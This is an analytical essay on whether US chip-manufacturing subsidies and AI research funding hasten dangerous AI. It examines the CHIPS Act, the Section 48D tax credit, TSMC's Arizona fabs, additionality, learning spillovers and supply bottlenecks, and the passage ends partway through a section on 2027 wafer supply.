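# Do US subsidies for chip manufacturing and AI research bring dangerous AI closer?

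## The argument that subsidies speed up AI, and what it assumes

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022, pays companies to build chip factories in the United States and funds scientific research, including AI research. Its stated purpose, according to Stanford HAI's *What the CHIPS and Science Act Means for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), was to "boost U.S. competitiveness against China". Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI think this spending could bring dangerous AI closer.

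Public money supports chips and AI in three ways. Factory subsidies lower the cost of building or equipping a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. They include $39 billion for manufacturing, according to the summary in Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS*, and a tax credit (Section 48D) that Congress first set at 25% of the investment. Chip research awards pay for work on manufacturing methods, packaging and design, out of $13 billion that also covers workforce training. AI research funding goes to scientists who study AI, through agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

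An AI timeline is the time until AI systems reach a stated level of capability, which forecasters usually give as a probability distribution over dates. Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could enable catastrophic harm, such as automating AI research, carrying out advanced cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The argument then takes four lines:

1. Subsidies add chips and research.
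2. More chips and more research bring dangerous capabilities earlier.
3. Earlier capabilities leave less time for safety work and for regulation.
4. So subsidies raise the probability of catastrophe.

### Who makes the argument

*Very Briefly: The CHIPS Act*, a post by Yadav on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied this reasoning to the act about six months after it passed. Yadav worried that more investment in the American chip industry could help companies such as OpenAI overcome any limits on computing power they then faced. Other governments seemed to be following, with a European Chips Act worth €43 billion in public and private money and a smaller British research project. Yadav put the American total at $280 billion over ten years, though most of that was research spending that Congress had authorised but still had to fund in later budgets. The post doesn't estimate how many extra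 chips the subsidies would buy or how much they would speed up AI. One commenter disputed the conclusion, arguing that chips made in the US and Europe are easier to regulate.

The reasoning predates the Act. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered whether progress in computer hardware is good, and Katja Grace summarized his answer for a reading group in *Superintelligence 27* (2015). Better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, which Bostrom thought was probably bad. It also lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they are building, and gives small and perhaps less careful projects a better chance. It enlarges the hardware overhang, a stock of computing power big enough that a new method could produce a sudden jump in capability. On Bostrom's account, then, abundant hardware could make AI more dangerous even if AI arrived no sooner.

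Garrison Lovely, a journalist, laid out the argument almost premise by premise in February 2024, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Lovely wrote in Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that many people in AI safety think more computing power raises existential risk by shortening timelines and by speeding up the takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Researchers and governments would then have less time both before and during that transition. Altman had argued a year earlier that short timelines were safer because they left less of an overhang of unused computing power. Lovely found that hard to square with a plan to make far more chips, and he seems right, because the overhang argument is a reason to build AI while chips are scarce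 and gives no reason to make more of them.

But Lovely was criticizing private investment far larger than any subsidy. He estimated that one percent of Altman's figure would nearly double a year's spending on chipmaking equipment. The CHIPS Act's $39 billion for factories is a little over half of that one percent, and the government pays it out over several years.

*How major governments can help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023) comes closest to making this argument about research funding. Its first suggestion is that governments avoid premature actions, such as expanding research on how to make AI systems more capable. But Karnofsky also wanted the National Science Foundation and DARPA to fund alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One research budget can fund both kinds of work, so its size alone is a poor guide to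 its effect on risk.

In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), AI researcher David Krueger proposes that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, which he expects would halt AI progress. He made the same case to a Canadian parliamentary committee, telling its members that superintelligent AI was about five years away if nobody acted (openparliament.ca). Even if removing all the chips would halt progress, a small increase in their supply might not speed it up. Production stops when an essential input is gone, however plentiful the others are, but adding one percent to that input may do nothing if something else is in short supply.

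### How an AI chip comes about

Whether a subsidy increases the supply of AI accelerators depends on which stage of production it funds. AI accelerators are chips built for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs.

Engineers first design a chip, using specialised software to lay out its circuits. Most chip design companies, including Nvidia and its main rival AMD, own no fabs and pay other companies to make their chips.

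The design then goes to a fab for wafer fabrication. Machines project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light, other machines etch away or deposit material, and the cycle repeats for each layer. Accelerators need leading-edge fabs, which use the newest manufacturing processes (in 2026, roughly the 3- and 2-nanometre generations). Taiwan's TSMC dominates this stage. Krueger puts Samsung and Intel perhaps a few years behind TSMC, and China's best manufacturer, SMIC, further back. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and it buys its lenses from Zeiss in Germany.

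An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to get data to the processor fast enough to run at full speed. HBM consists of stacked memory chips, which specialist manufacturers such as South Korea's SK Hynix make in their own fabs. A further step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC's version for AI accelerators is called CoWoS.

The finished accelerators go into servers, which are housed in data centres with fast networks, cooling and a large electricity supply. An Nvidia H100, one of the most common AI chips in mid-2025, cost around $30,000 and had to run in a data centre, according to If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* According to the same page, such chips have tens to thousands of times the performance of an ordinary computer's processor on AI work.

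Chip production can involve more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The paper concludes that losing one input can stop output far downstream even when every other component is available. Economists would call the scarce input the binding bottleneck, because it limits total output however much there is of everything else. A new fab yields more accelerators if the industry is short of processor wafers, but if it is short of memory or packaging, the extra wafers sit unused or become chips for phones and cars.

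### Why compute matters

The second premise holds only if compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, drives much of AI progress. The evidence for this is fairly good for the most capable models.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) used a regression to divide the benchmark performance of leading language models among compute, methods shared across the industry, and techniques private to one company. Scaling up compute accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model from the year to September 2023, and 88% for the best model from July 2024 to March 2025. The training compute of top models rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the estimated gains from better methods. Among smaller models, however, performance at a lower level of compute rose slightly because methods improved. Extra chips therefore probably affect when a capability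 first appears more than when it becomes cheap enough to spread.

Better methods may depend on compute. The compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, according to earlier work cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The paper attributes most of the measured progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. The first was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the second was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that is right, slower growth in compute would also slow the measured progress in algorithms, which would strengthen the second premise. However, the result rests partly on extrapolation and covers only pre-training, the first and most general phase of training.

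Neither study addresses where chips are made. A model trains equally well on chips from Arizona or Taiwan, so progress at the frontier depends on how much compute developers can get in total.

Developers also divide compute among capabilities research, safety research, and serving customers (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Gan reads one frontier company's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. A considerable share of any extra chips would therefore probably go to research, though the 73% figure doesn't separate safety work from the rest.

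### The timeline effect and the risk effect

People often confuse how much sooner a subsidy brings an AI capability with how much more likely it makes a catastrophe.

The timeline effect is the number of days or months by which a policy brings a capability forward, compared with no policy. If the capability would arrive at date T₀ without the subsidy and at T₁ with it, the timeline effect is T₀ − T₁, and a negative value means delay. The risk effect is the chance of catastrophe with the subsidy minus the chance without it. It is possible in principle, though not necessarily likely, for a subsidy to make AI both sooner and safer, which would be a positive timeline effect and a negative risk effect.

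Both definitions refer to the counterfactual, a world without the subsidy, which nobody can observe. In an invented example, a subsidised fab in Arizona makes 100,000 wafers a year, but without the subsidy its owner would have built a fab in Taiwan making 80,000. The subsidy therefore adds 20,000 wafers a year to world output, and only this additional output can change an AI timeline. Economists use "additionality" to mean the share of subsidised activity that would not have happened anywhere without the subsidy, which is 20% in this example.

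There is decent evidence that subsidies influence when companies build in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* records that several companies postponed American projects before the Commerce Department began to announce final awards in the second half of 2024, and that some of them blamed uncertainty about federal funding. Others blamed a lack of skilled workers, and customer demand seems to have shaped some schedules. These delays are much weaker evidence about how subsidies affect world capacity, because a company that postpones a fab in Ohio may be expanding one in Korea.

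The effect on risk also depends on what people would have done with the lost time. Suppose a subsidy brings a dangerous capability forward by a month. The loss is serious if safety researchers would have used that month well or a law would have taken effect during it, but slight if little would have changed.

Some people value delay very highly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. But according to Gan, the group wants rules for how the time is used, including a minimum share of compute for safety research. A month of delay gained by cancelling a subsidy would come with no such rules, so it would presumably be worth less.

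Even in a model where misaligned AI is the only danger, slowing down both raises and lowers risk. Gan distinguishes state risk, which builds up for every month that a system of a given capability is in use, from step risk, which comes with each gain in capability regardless of speed. Slower progress leaves step risk unchanged and lengthens exposure to state risk, but it also gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new level of capability. A subsidy that speeds up progress shortens that exposure and leaves less time for safety knowledge to grow. The third premise therefore tacitly assumes that the lost safety knowledge would have reduced risk more than the shorter exposure does. That need not be true, but it is plausible when safety research is advancing quickly and needs time more than it needs better models to study.

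### The steps the argument needs

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists a fall in general AI funding and a reduction in available compute among the ways to slow AI, so Grace plainly takes the link between inputs and speed seriously. She also suspects that people thinking about AI risk have a bad habit of treating any nonzero force as if it were arbitrarily strong, and that warning applies to subsidies. Once its hidden assumptions are stated, the four-line argument becomes six claims. Some of these, if false, would only shrink the effect towards zero, while others could reverse it.

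1. *The subsidy creates capacity that nobody would have built elsewhere.* If the fab only moves, little changes. The sign of the timeline effect could turn if moving costs output. A commenter on David Manheim's essay *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* (2025) guessed that a fab takes two to three years to build in Taiwan and took four in Arizona. A company that builds in the slower place, instead of the faster one, delivers its chips later.

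2. *The capacity relieves whatever is in shortest supply.* If memory, packaging or electricity is the binding bottleneck, more wafers add no accelerators. The effect can vanish here, but it has no obvious way to reverse.

3. *The chips arrive in time.* Manheim argues that policies for building fabs matter over the next decade and not before 2028, which is too late if AI takes off soon. Late chips cannot bring forward a capability that already exists. They could still raise the number of copies of a dangerous system that someone can run, so the risk effect may survive when the timeline effect is zero.

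4. *AI developers get the extra compute and use it to advance capabilities.* Customers might absorb much of it. If enough went to safety research instead, the risk effect could turn negative.

5. *Public research money adds to research at the frontier.* Grants can crowd out private work, for example by bidding up the wages of a fixed number of researchers. The timeline effect could turn if grants draw people away from frontier companies into slower or unrelated work, and the risk effect could turn if the grants pay for alignment research.

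6. *Earlier arrival makes catastrophe more likely.* The sign is most open to dispute here. Faster progress shortens exposure to state risk, and some people have argued that it also prevents a hardware overhang from building up, an argument that If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* calls "pretty bad". A subsidy might also lower risk without touching the date, if it puts the factories under governments that are more willing or more able to control what the chips are used for.

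## Whether factory subsidies add chip capacity or only move it

How much the factory subsidies could change an AI timeline depends on their additionality, which is much harder to measure than their size.

### What the government pays

The United States supports chip factories with grants and a tax credit. Congress set aside $52.7 billion for semiconductors, of which the largest item was $39 billion for manufacturing incentives (Kannan and Feldgoise, *After the CHIPS Act*, 2022). Companies apply to the Commerce Department for money from this fixed sum, but the Section 48D tax credit has no overall limit. Any company that builds a qualifying chip or equipment plant can claim a percentage of its investment, in cash if the credit exceeds its tax bill. Congress raised the rate from 25% to 35% in 2025 for property that enters service after 31 December 2025.

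For most recipients, the credit is worth more than the grants. Intel booked $5.4 billion in credits in 2025, seven times its grants for the year, according to a November 2026 review of securities filings by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants the credit to end.

To qualify for the credit under current law, a project must begin construction by 31 December 2026. Holland & Knight, a law firm, says a company can meet this deadline by starting significant physical work, such as pouring a foundation, or by spending at least 5% of the property's final cost. Clearing the site or signing a contract doesn't count. Property that enters service by the end of 2036 automatically meets a separate requirement that work be continuous. So if the credit expires, new projects won't qualify, but the government may keep paying for existing ones for another ten years.

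Nobody knows what the tax credit will cost, and estimates vary widely because the total depends on how much companies build. When the act passed, congressional forecasters expected the credit to cost $24.3 billion between 2022 and 2031, and the official estimate for the later increase to 35% is another $14.9 billion. Cato estimates that the official figures, after revisions, now imply a total of more than $70 billion. One outside report estimated that the original 25% credit alone would cost $100 billion. CHIPS Communities United, a coalition of labour and environmental groups, used announced investments to estimate a cost of $205.6 billion for the current version, which Cato thinks is probably too high.

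Congress may still extend the credit. On 19 November 2026, Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced S.5809, which would push the deadline back five years. Their states host large Samsung and TSMC plants. The bill was before the Senate Finance Committee in late November (박, 2026, *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*). The committee's chair and its senior Democrat had jointly called for an extension in August (Leddy, *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*). Cato says an extension could become part of a year-end tax package, and estimates that a permanent credit would cost between $125 billion and $325 billion over ten years.

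These sums are large for a government programme but fairly small for the chip industry. TSMC alone spent $40.64 billion on plant and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. That is more than the whole CHIPS Act budget for manufacturing incentives. If its cost were spread evenly from 2022 to 2036, the credit would cost about $5 billion a year by the official estimate and about $14 billion by the highest outside estimate, while TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026.

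Private companies have announced more than $825 billion of American chip projects since the act, by 박's count. If they built all of it and all of it qualified for the 35% credit, the credit would cost about $289 billion, roughly four times the official estimate. Either that estimate is much too low, or a large part of the announced investment will miss the deadline, fail to qualify or never happen. Both are probably true to some extent, so announcements aren't a reliable measure of added capacity.

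### Windfalls, relocated fabs and new capacity

Suppose a company builds a fab in Texas and collects the credit. If it would have built the same fab there anyway, the credit is a windfall for its shareholders. If it would have built the fab in South Korea, the credit moved it to Texas. The credit adds no world capacity in either case. Most of the public argument is still about windfalls and relocation, because those determine whether taxpayers get American factories for their money.

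Cato argues that most of the credit is a windfall. Private spending on building computer, electronic and electrical factories, including battery plants, rose from an annual rate of about $7 billion in early 2021 to $45 billion by August 2022, when the act became law. Several of the biggest projects also predate the law. TSMC announced its Arizona fab in May 2020, Intel broke ground in Arizona in September 2021, and Samsung and Texas Instruments announced Texas fabs that November. Cato also cites Jack Salmon, who matched grants to project announcements and found that 65% of the grant dollars he could match went to projects announced before the act became law, and 27% to projects announced before the bill was introduced.

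Companies may have built early because they expected the money. Cato answers, fairly convincingly, that the credit excluded spending before enactment, so a company that expected it had a reason to wait. But the dates of first announcements are weaker evidence than Cato suggests. TSMC announced most of its planned Arizona investment years after 2020, and an early start on one building doesn't show how many more would have followed without subsidies. The Congressional Research Service also recorded delays among companies waiting for federal awards, which suggests that the money influenced some decisions. Salmon's 65% is a rough guide at best, since a project can be planned before a subsidy and still depend on it, while a later one might have gone ahead without help.

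Windfalls are hard to spot from outside because government money mixes with a company's other cash. Tech Times notes that GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker with up to $1.5 billion in CHIPS Act funding, announced $500 million of share buybacks in 2026. The buybacks don't show what the company would have built without the funding, even though they look bad.

The industry's main evidence is about where companies invest. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) relies on projections it made with Boston Consulting Group. As reported by Tech Times, they put the US share of the world's spending on chip plants and equipment through 2032 at 28% with the tax credit in place, compared with 9% without the CHIPS Act. SIA's *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit* (2026) describes a letter in which it and 17 other business groups asked Congress to keep the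 credit. SEMI (2026), a trade association for the chip supply chain, warned in July that the credit's expiry threatened billions of dollars in planned American investment. At a House hearing in April, the head of a technology industry group called the coming expiry "a disaster for manufacturers", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Leaders Urge Congress to Boost Chip Policy to Win AI Race* (2026).

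Even if the projections are right, a rise in the US share from 9% to 28% doesn't show whether total world spending grew. If the world would have spent $100 with or without the subsidies, the United States gained $19 and other countries lost $19. At the other extreme, if no other country cut back, world spending rose to about $126, and the United States received about $35 of it, or 28%. The same percentages are therefore consistent with an additionality of zero or of about three quarters.

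One historical case suggests that subsidised factories can displace factories elsewhere. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive and a supporter of the credit, wrote in November 2026, in an article that 박 quotes, that China made almost no flat-panel displays in 2004 but had 72% of the world market for LCD panels by 2024, after heavy state funding. Samsung and LG eventually left the LCD business. Gelsinger meant this as a warning about what China could do in chips. But if subsidised factories drive out others, a count of the new ones overstates how much capacity the world has gained.

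Kannan and Feldgoise were more optimistic and claimed that the act would expand the world's total fabrication capacity. They wrote in late 2022, after a general chip shortage in which Asian fabs had been running nearly full. Their expectation was reasonable, but a shortage gives companies a strong reason to build more even without subsidies.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC is the most important test case because it dominates the fabrication of AI accelerators. In July 2026, it added $100 billion to the $165 billion it had already pledged to invest in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. TechSpot reports that the site could eventually have ten fabs and two packaging plants. That total equals a little over four years of spending by the whole company at its 2026 rate.

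Public support for the site could also be large. According to Cato, estimates from the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, implied in January 2025 that TSMC's Arizona project could qualify for $16.25 billion in tax credits, or 25% of a $65 billion investment. At the new rate of 35%, a $265 billion investment would earn almost $93 billion if every dollar qualified. But much of the investment may not qualify unless Congress extends the credit's deadline, because TSMC hasn't said when it will build the latest additions.

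Even so, most of TSMC's expansion is still in Taiwan. The company had nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide in October 2026, according to 张's report on its results call, *台积电法说会*. Over the next few years it plans to build thirteen leading-edge and advanced packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. So at most about 30% of these new plants will be in the United States, though the share of capacity could be somewhat different because plants vary in size.

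TSMC's managers mostly attribute the expansion to demand. In a CNBC interview reposted by RecentlyHeard, finance chief Wendell Huang described a "multi-year demand mega trend" among customers, though he also mentioned strong government support. TSMC has said that the pace of its newest Arizona investment will depend on market demand. Executives have reasons to flatter both customers and governments, so no single remark deserves much weight, but the company's profits also suggest that demand is driving the expansion.

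TSMC (2025) forecast that its overseas fabs would lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later, and it repeated the forecast in July 2026. Yet its gross margin in the third quarter of 2026 was still 66.4%. The reduction equals the overseas fabs' share of revenue multiplied by the gap between margins in Taiwan and abroad. If overseas fabs brought in 10% of revenue (an assumed figure), a reduction of 2.5 points would mean a gap of 25 points, or a margin of about 44% abroad and 69% in Taiwan. At that margin, TSMC probably doesn't need a subsidy to make expanding abroad worthwhile, although subsidies may already account for part of the margin.

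A subsidy might still lead TSMC to build more, most plausibly by easing its fear of a glut. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, has acknowledged that adding up every customer's forecast would exaggerate demand, and a fab for 2-nanometre chips costs between $25 billion and $35 billion. A cautious company may therefore build less than its customers ask for. If the government pays a third of the cost, the company loses less money on a half-empty fab and can take a slightly bigger risk.

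On balance, demand seems to determine how much TSMC builds, and subsidies have more influence on where. Intel may be different, since it has less money to spare and the federal government now owns part of it. For Intel the credit could make the difference between a fab and no fab. But Cato finds that Intel accounts for two-thirds of the credits that companies have disclosed with a dollar figure, and that Texas Instruments, Wolfspeed and Applied Materials bring the share to 90%. Texas Instruments mostly makes analogue chips, Wolfspeed makes power electronics and Applied Materials makes chipmaking machines, so a good deal of any new capacity there would have little to do with AI accelerators. (TSMC reports its credits together with other incentives, and Samsung and SK Hynix don't file with American regulators, so the disclosed figures leave out much of the money closest to AI.)

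### How far the credit covers the extra cost

A fab costs at least 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, according to figures in Tech Times. At a 30% premium, a fab that would cost $20 billion in Taiwan costs $26 billion in the United States, and a 35% credit on the whole amount is worth $9.1 billion. Of that, $6 billion only offsets the extra cost of building in America. The remaining $3.1 billion makes the fab about 15% cheaper than it would be in Taiwan, and only this part gives the company a reason to build capacity that it would not otherwise have built anywhere.

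The original 25% credit on the same fab was worth $6.5 billion, only $0.5 billion more than the extra cost. The 2025 increase to 35% therefore did more to add capacity, rather than only move it, than one would expect from a rise of ten percentage points.

Tech Times attributes 40% to 70% of the gap to other governments' subsidies, or $2.4 billion to $4.2 billion of the $6 billion in this example. A good part of the American credit therefore matches subsidies a company could get abroad.

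Estimates of the gap differ because they compare different things. The 30% figure comes from industry research on the cost of building and running a fab over ten years, after incentives. Huang told CNBC that construction costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. That ratio makes sense only for the building work, because most of the money in a leading-edge fab goes on machines, which companies buy on a world market at about the same price wherever they install them. If the ratio applied to the whole fab, the $100 billion that TSMC added in July would pay for about one fab, but TechSpot estimates it will pay for roughly four.

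The table below shows the example on each basis. The rows on building work split the $20 billion into $4 billion for the building and $16 billion for machines. The ten-year row adds $20 billion of running costs in Taiwan, which the credit doesn't cover. The split and the running costs are both invented.

| Basis of comparison ($ billion) | Taiwan | United States | Extra cost | Credit | Credit minus extra cost |
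|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment 30% higher, 35% credit | 20 | 26 | 6 | 9.1 | +3.1 |
| Investment 30% higher, 25% credit | 20 | 26 | 6 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| Building work four times as costly, 35% credit | 20 | 32 | 12 | 11.2 | −0.8 |
| Building work five times as costly, 35% credit | 20 | 36 | 16 | 12.6 | −3.4 |
| Ten-year costs all 30% higher, 35% credit | 40 | 52 | 12 | 9.1 | −2.9 |

In the last three rows, the fab still costs more in America after the credit. A company free to choose would build in Taiwan, and one that went to Arizona for some other reason would have no financial incentive to build more than it had planned. A company breaks even with a 35% credit if the investment cost in America is about 54% higher than in Taiwan.

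Some companies can't freely choose where to build, perhaps because their customers insist on American chips or because they have no sites elsewhere. For these companies, the full $9.1 billion credit is a price cut, lowering the cost of a fab from $26 billion to $16.9 billion. This weakens Cato's argument, because even if the credit is a windfall on nine fabs that a company would have built in America anyway, it could still make a tenth one profitable.

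If every 1% cut in the cost of a fab leads companies to build 0.5% to 1% more, a common sort of assumption for business investment, then a 15% cut adds roughly 8% to 16% to capacity. About 7% to 13% of the resulting total would not have been built without the subsidy. For a company that can only build in America, the cut is 35% and the additional share is about 15% to 26%. Where the extra cost of building in America exceeds the credit, the share is zero. For TSMC's $265 billion project, 7% to 13% comes to between $19 billion and $36 billion, or about one additional fab over the life of the project. Even that may be too high if demand and engineering capacity limit TSMC's expansion more than cost does.

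### Whether extra production makes all chips cheaper

Subsidies could also raise output indirectly, by lowering costs. Chipmakers' costs fall as they gain experience with a manufacturing process, and if what they learn spreads across borders, a subsidised fab in one country can reduce costs in others.

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimated how past output affects the cost of producing chips, using 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019. The respondents were companies that design chips and pay others to make them. They reported how many wafers they had bought, at what price and in which country. The economists used a model of supply and demand to infer production costs from those prices, then related the costs to past output.

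In their model a supplier's experience with one generation of chips is

H = 1 + A + 0.18B + 0.14C,

where A is its own past output of that generation, B its past output of other generations, and C the past output of the same generation in other countries. Costs are proportional to H raised to the power −0.36, so they fall by about 22% every time H doubles. One wafer made abroad teaches a supplier only a seventh as much as one it makes itself. But the rest of the world often makes more than seven times as many, so foreign experience can matter more in total.

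The result depends heavily on these spillovers. When Goldberg and colleagues assumed that suppliers learn only from their own output of the same generation, they estimated that costs fall by 4.5% per doubling. The estimate rose to 12.4% when they added learning from other generations, and to 22.3% (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 27.9%) when they added learning across borders. They infer cross-border learning partly from the low prices at which latecomers start. China, for instance, started making 90-nanometre chips at a much lower price than Taiwan and Japan, the early leaders. The economists concede that state support for Chinese fabs in their first years could produce the same pattern, though latecomers in other countries also started at low prices.

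A realistic subsidy would lower costs modestly. If extra production raised a supplier's total experience by 5%, its costs would fall by about 1.7%. Moving production from Taiwan to Arizona adds nothing to the world's total experience, because American workers gain the practice that Taiwanese workers lose. The estimates treat each country as a single supplier, so they don't measure how well TSMC passes lessons between its own sites. It presumably does this better than rival companies learn from each other.

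Goldberg and colleagues explain why a subsidy might or might not raise world chip output. It lowers the price of chips for buyers everywhere, but it also takes business from unsubsidised producers, who may then make less. Which effect is larger depends on how freely knowledge spreads and how efficient the subsidised producers are. They hadn't yet simulated the effect on world output in the February 2026 version of their paper, and they left out memory chips, so their figures don't cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

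Their evidence suggests that other countries also subsidise chip production, which makes it harder to tell what would happen without US subsidies. After allowing for wages, quality and technology, they found that production costs were 4% to 7% lower in every other producing region than in Taiwan, with the smallest difference in the United States. They interpret these differences as the average effect of production subsidies. South Korea announced a $72 billion package in 2021, compared with the CHIPS Act's $39 billion. A fab that leaves Arizona because it can't get a tax credit may therefore go to another country that subsidises it.

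American subsidies may also provoke foreign ones. If South Korea or Japan responds to Section 48D by raising its own support, fabs get cheaper everywhere, and the world may end up with more of them than American money alone would have produced. Gelsinger uses similar logic to argue for extending the credit, noting that the third round of China's national chip fund, at about $47.5 billion, is larger than the CHIPS Act's manufacturing budget. Goldberg and colleagues think such a contest could raise world output, particularly if early experience brings the largest savings. Nobody seems to have estimated by how much, so even if the additionality figures above are about right for the credit alone, they could be too low once foreign responses are included.

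### How subsidies could reduce output

A subsidy could add chip capacity or only move it, but it could also leave the world with fewer chips if it draws scarce people or machines to places where they produce less.

The credit can make up for the higher costs of building in the US, but it can't as easily make up for a shortage of experienced engineers. When TSMC wanted to bring technicians from Taiwan to train its Arizona staff, a group of local building unions asked Congress to block 500 visas, according to Tech Times. If a team of experts needs two years to bring a new fab into production in Taiwan and three in Arizona, then in six years it can open three fabs in Taiwan or two in Arizona, whatever the government pays. Lithography machines also produce fewer chips if they wait longer in an unfinished building.

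This loss occurs only if a shortage of experts is what limits TSMC's expansion. The company recently added another 3-nanometre fab in Taiwan to its plans while speeding up work in Arizona, which suggests it isn't yet building less in one place to build more in the other. But Wei has called the current pace of expansion unprecedented, and a company with nearly 25 projects under way may well run short of people who have opened a fab before. Once the Arizona staff have learned the job, the effect could reverse, because TSMC would then have more experienced people than if it had stayed in Taiwan.

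Tariffs could do more damage. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced computing chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The tariff probably has little direct effect on American AI developers because it exempts chips imported for American data centres. The administration has left open the possibility of broader tariffs, which could matter much more. If sellers passed on a 25% tariff in full, a buyer with a fixed budget would get 20% fewer chips.

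Tariffs on chipmaking machines would also offset part of the credit. At the April hearing, an Intel executive asked for an exemption for machines that nobody makes in the United States. Suppose $8 billion of the machines in the example were imports subject to a 25% tariff. The tariff would add $2 billion to the cost of the fab, or $1.3 billion after applying the credit to the higher amount, and the advantage over Taiwan would shrink from $3.1 billion to $1.8 billion.

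Gelsinger argues that tariffs give companies a reason to build in America and the credit makes it affordable. Together they may well move factories, but a tariff makes American fabs more attractive by making foreign chips more expensive, which does not lower the cost of chips overall. If both policies apply, AI developers end up with more compute only if the extra capacity the credit encourages outweighs the purchases the tariff discourages. Those lost purchases count against the subsidy only to the extent that the tariff depended on it. The January tariff would probably have existed anyway, since it came by presidential proclamation and the credit came from Congress.

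## Which shortages limit AI chips, and when subsidised capacity arrives

Even if a subsidy leads a company to build a fab that nobody would otherwise have built, AI developers get more accelerators only when the industry is short of wafers at the time the fab opens. For TSMC's first two Arizona fabs, the time from announcement to production is about five years.

### Output as a minimum of four inputs

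A working accelerator depends on leading-edge wafers for its processor, advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and data-centre space with enough electricity. A surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another. Let W, P, M and D be the number of accelerators that a year's supply of each input could support. The number that developers can put to work that year is then

N = min(W, P, M, D).

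The invented figures below show what this means for a subsidy.

| Millions of accelerators a year | Wafers (W) | Packaging (P) | Memory (M) | Powered space (D) | Output (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 24 | 28 | 25 | 27 | 24 |
| 10% more packaging | 24 | 30.8 | 25 | 27 | 24 |
| 10% more wafers | 26.4 | 28 | 25 | 27 | 25 |
| 10% more wafers and 10% more memory | 26.4 | 28 | 27.5 | 27 | 26.4 |

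Packaging is plentiful in this example, so subsidising it doesn't raise AI chip output. A subsidy that increases wafer supply by 10% raises output by only about 4%, because memory then runs short.

Wafers were plentiful when Nvidia was making the H100. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported at the time that weak demand for PCs and phones had left TSMC's 5-nanometre lines less than 70% full, and that Nvidia had no trouble getting wafers. A subsidy for another 5-nanometre fab would have left more machines idle without increasing H100 production.

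The formula is too strict over longer periods, because companies find substitutes. Amazon will probably start using Intel's packaging for some of its accelerators in 2027, and Google in 2028. TSMC can also give AI customers wafers it had set aside for phones.

### What is scarce now, and what may be scarce by 2029

In early 2026 the main limit on AI chips was the supply of wafers, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), which SemiAnalysis published in March. Nearly every major family of accelerators was moving to N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process, along with many of the processors and network chips used in the same servers. Until then, N3 had mostly been used for phone and PC chips. TSMC was slow to respond to the AI building boom, which began in late 2022, and its capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. It also had too few cleanrooms, the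 dust-free halls that house chipmaking machines, so Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short of demand for another two years.

They estimate that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. Phones are the largest remaining use, at about 437,000 wafers in 2026. If TSMC gave 5% of those wafers to AI customers, it could make roughly 100,000 more Nvidia Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more Google TPU v7s. Diverting 25% would yield about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs, if there were enough memory and packaging for them.

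The larger diversion works out at six to seven Rubins per wafer, so a new fab that supplied 100,000 extra N3 wafers a year could add about 640,000 Rubins. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm and news outlet, expects the world to ship 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導*. The fab would add about 2.5% to that number, and somewhat more to the total computing power, since a Rubin is faster than most accelerators. Some of the fab's wafers might go back to phone makers who had lost theirs, though that is less likely in 2027, when AI will already have taken most of what phones used.

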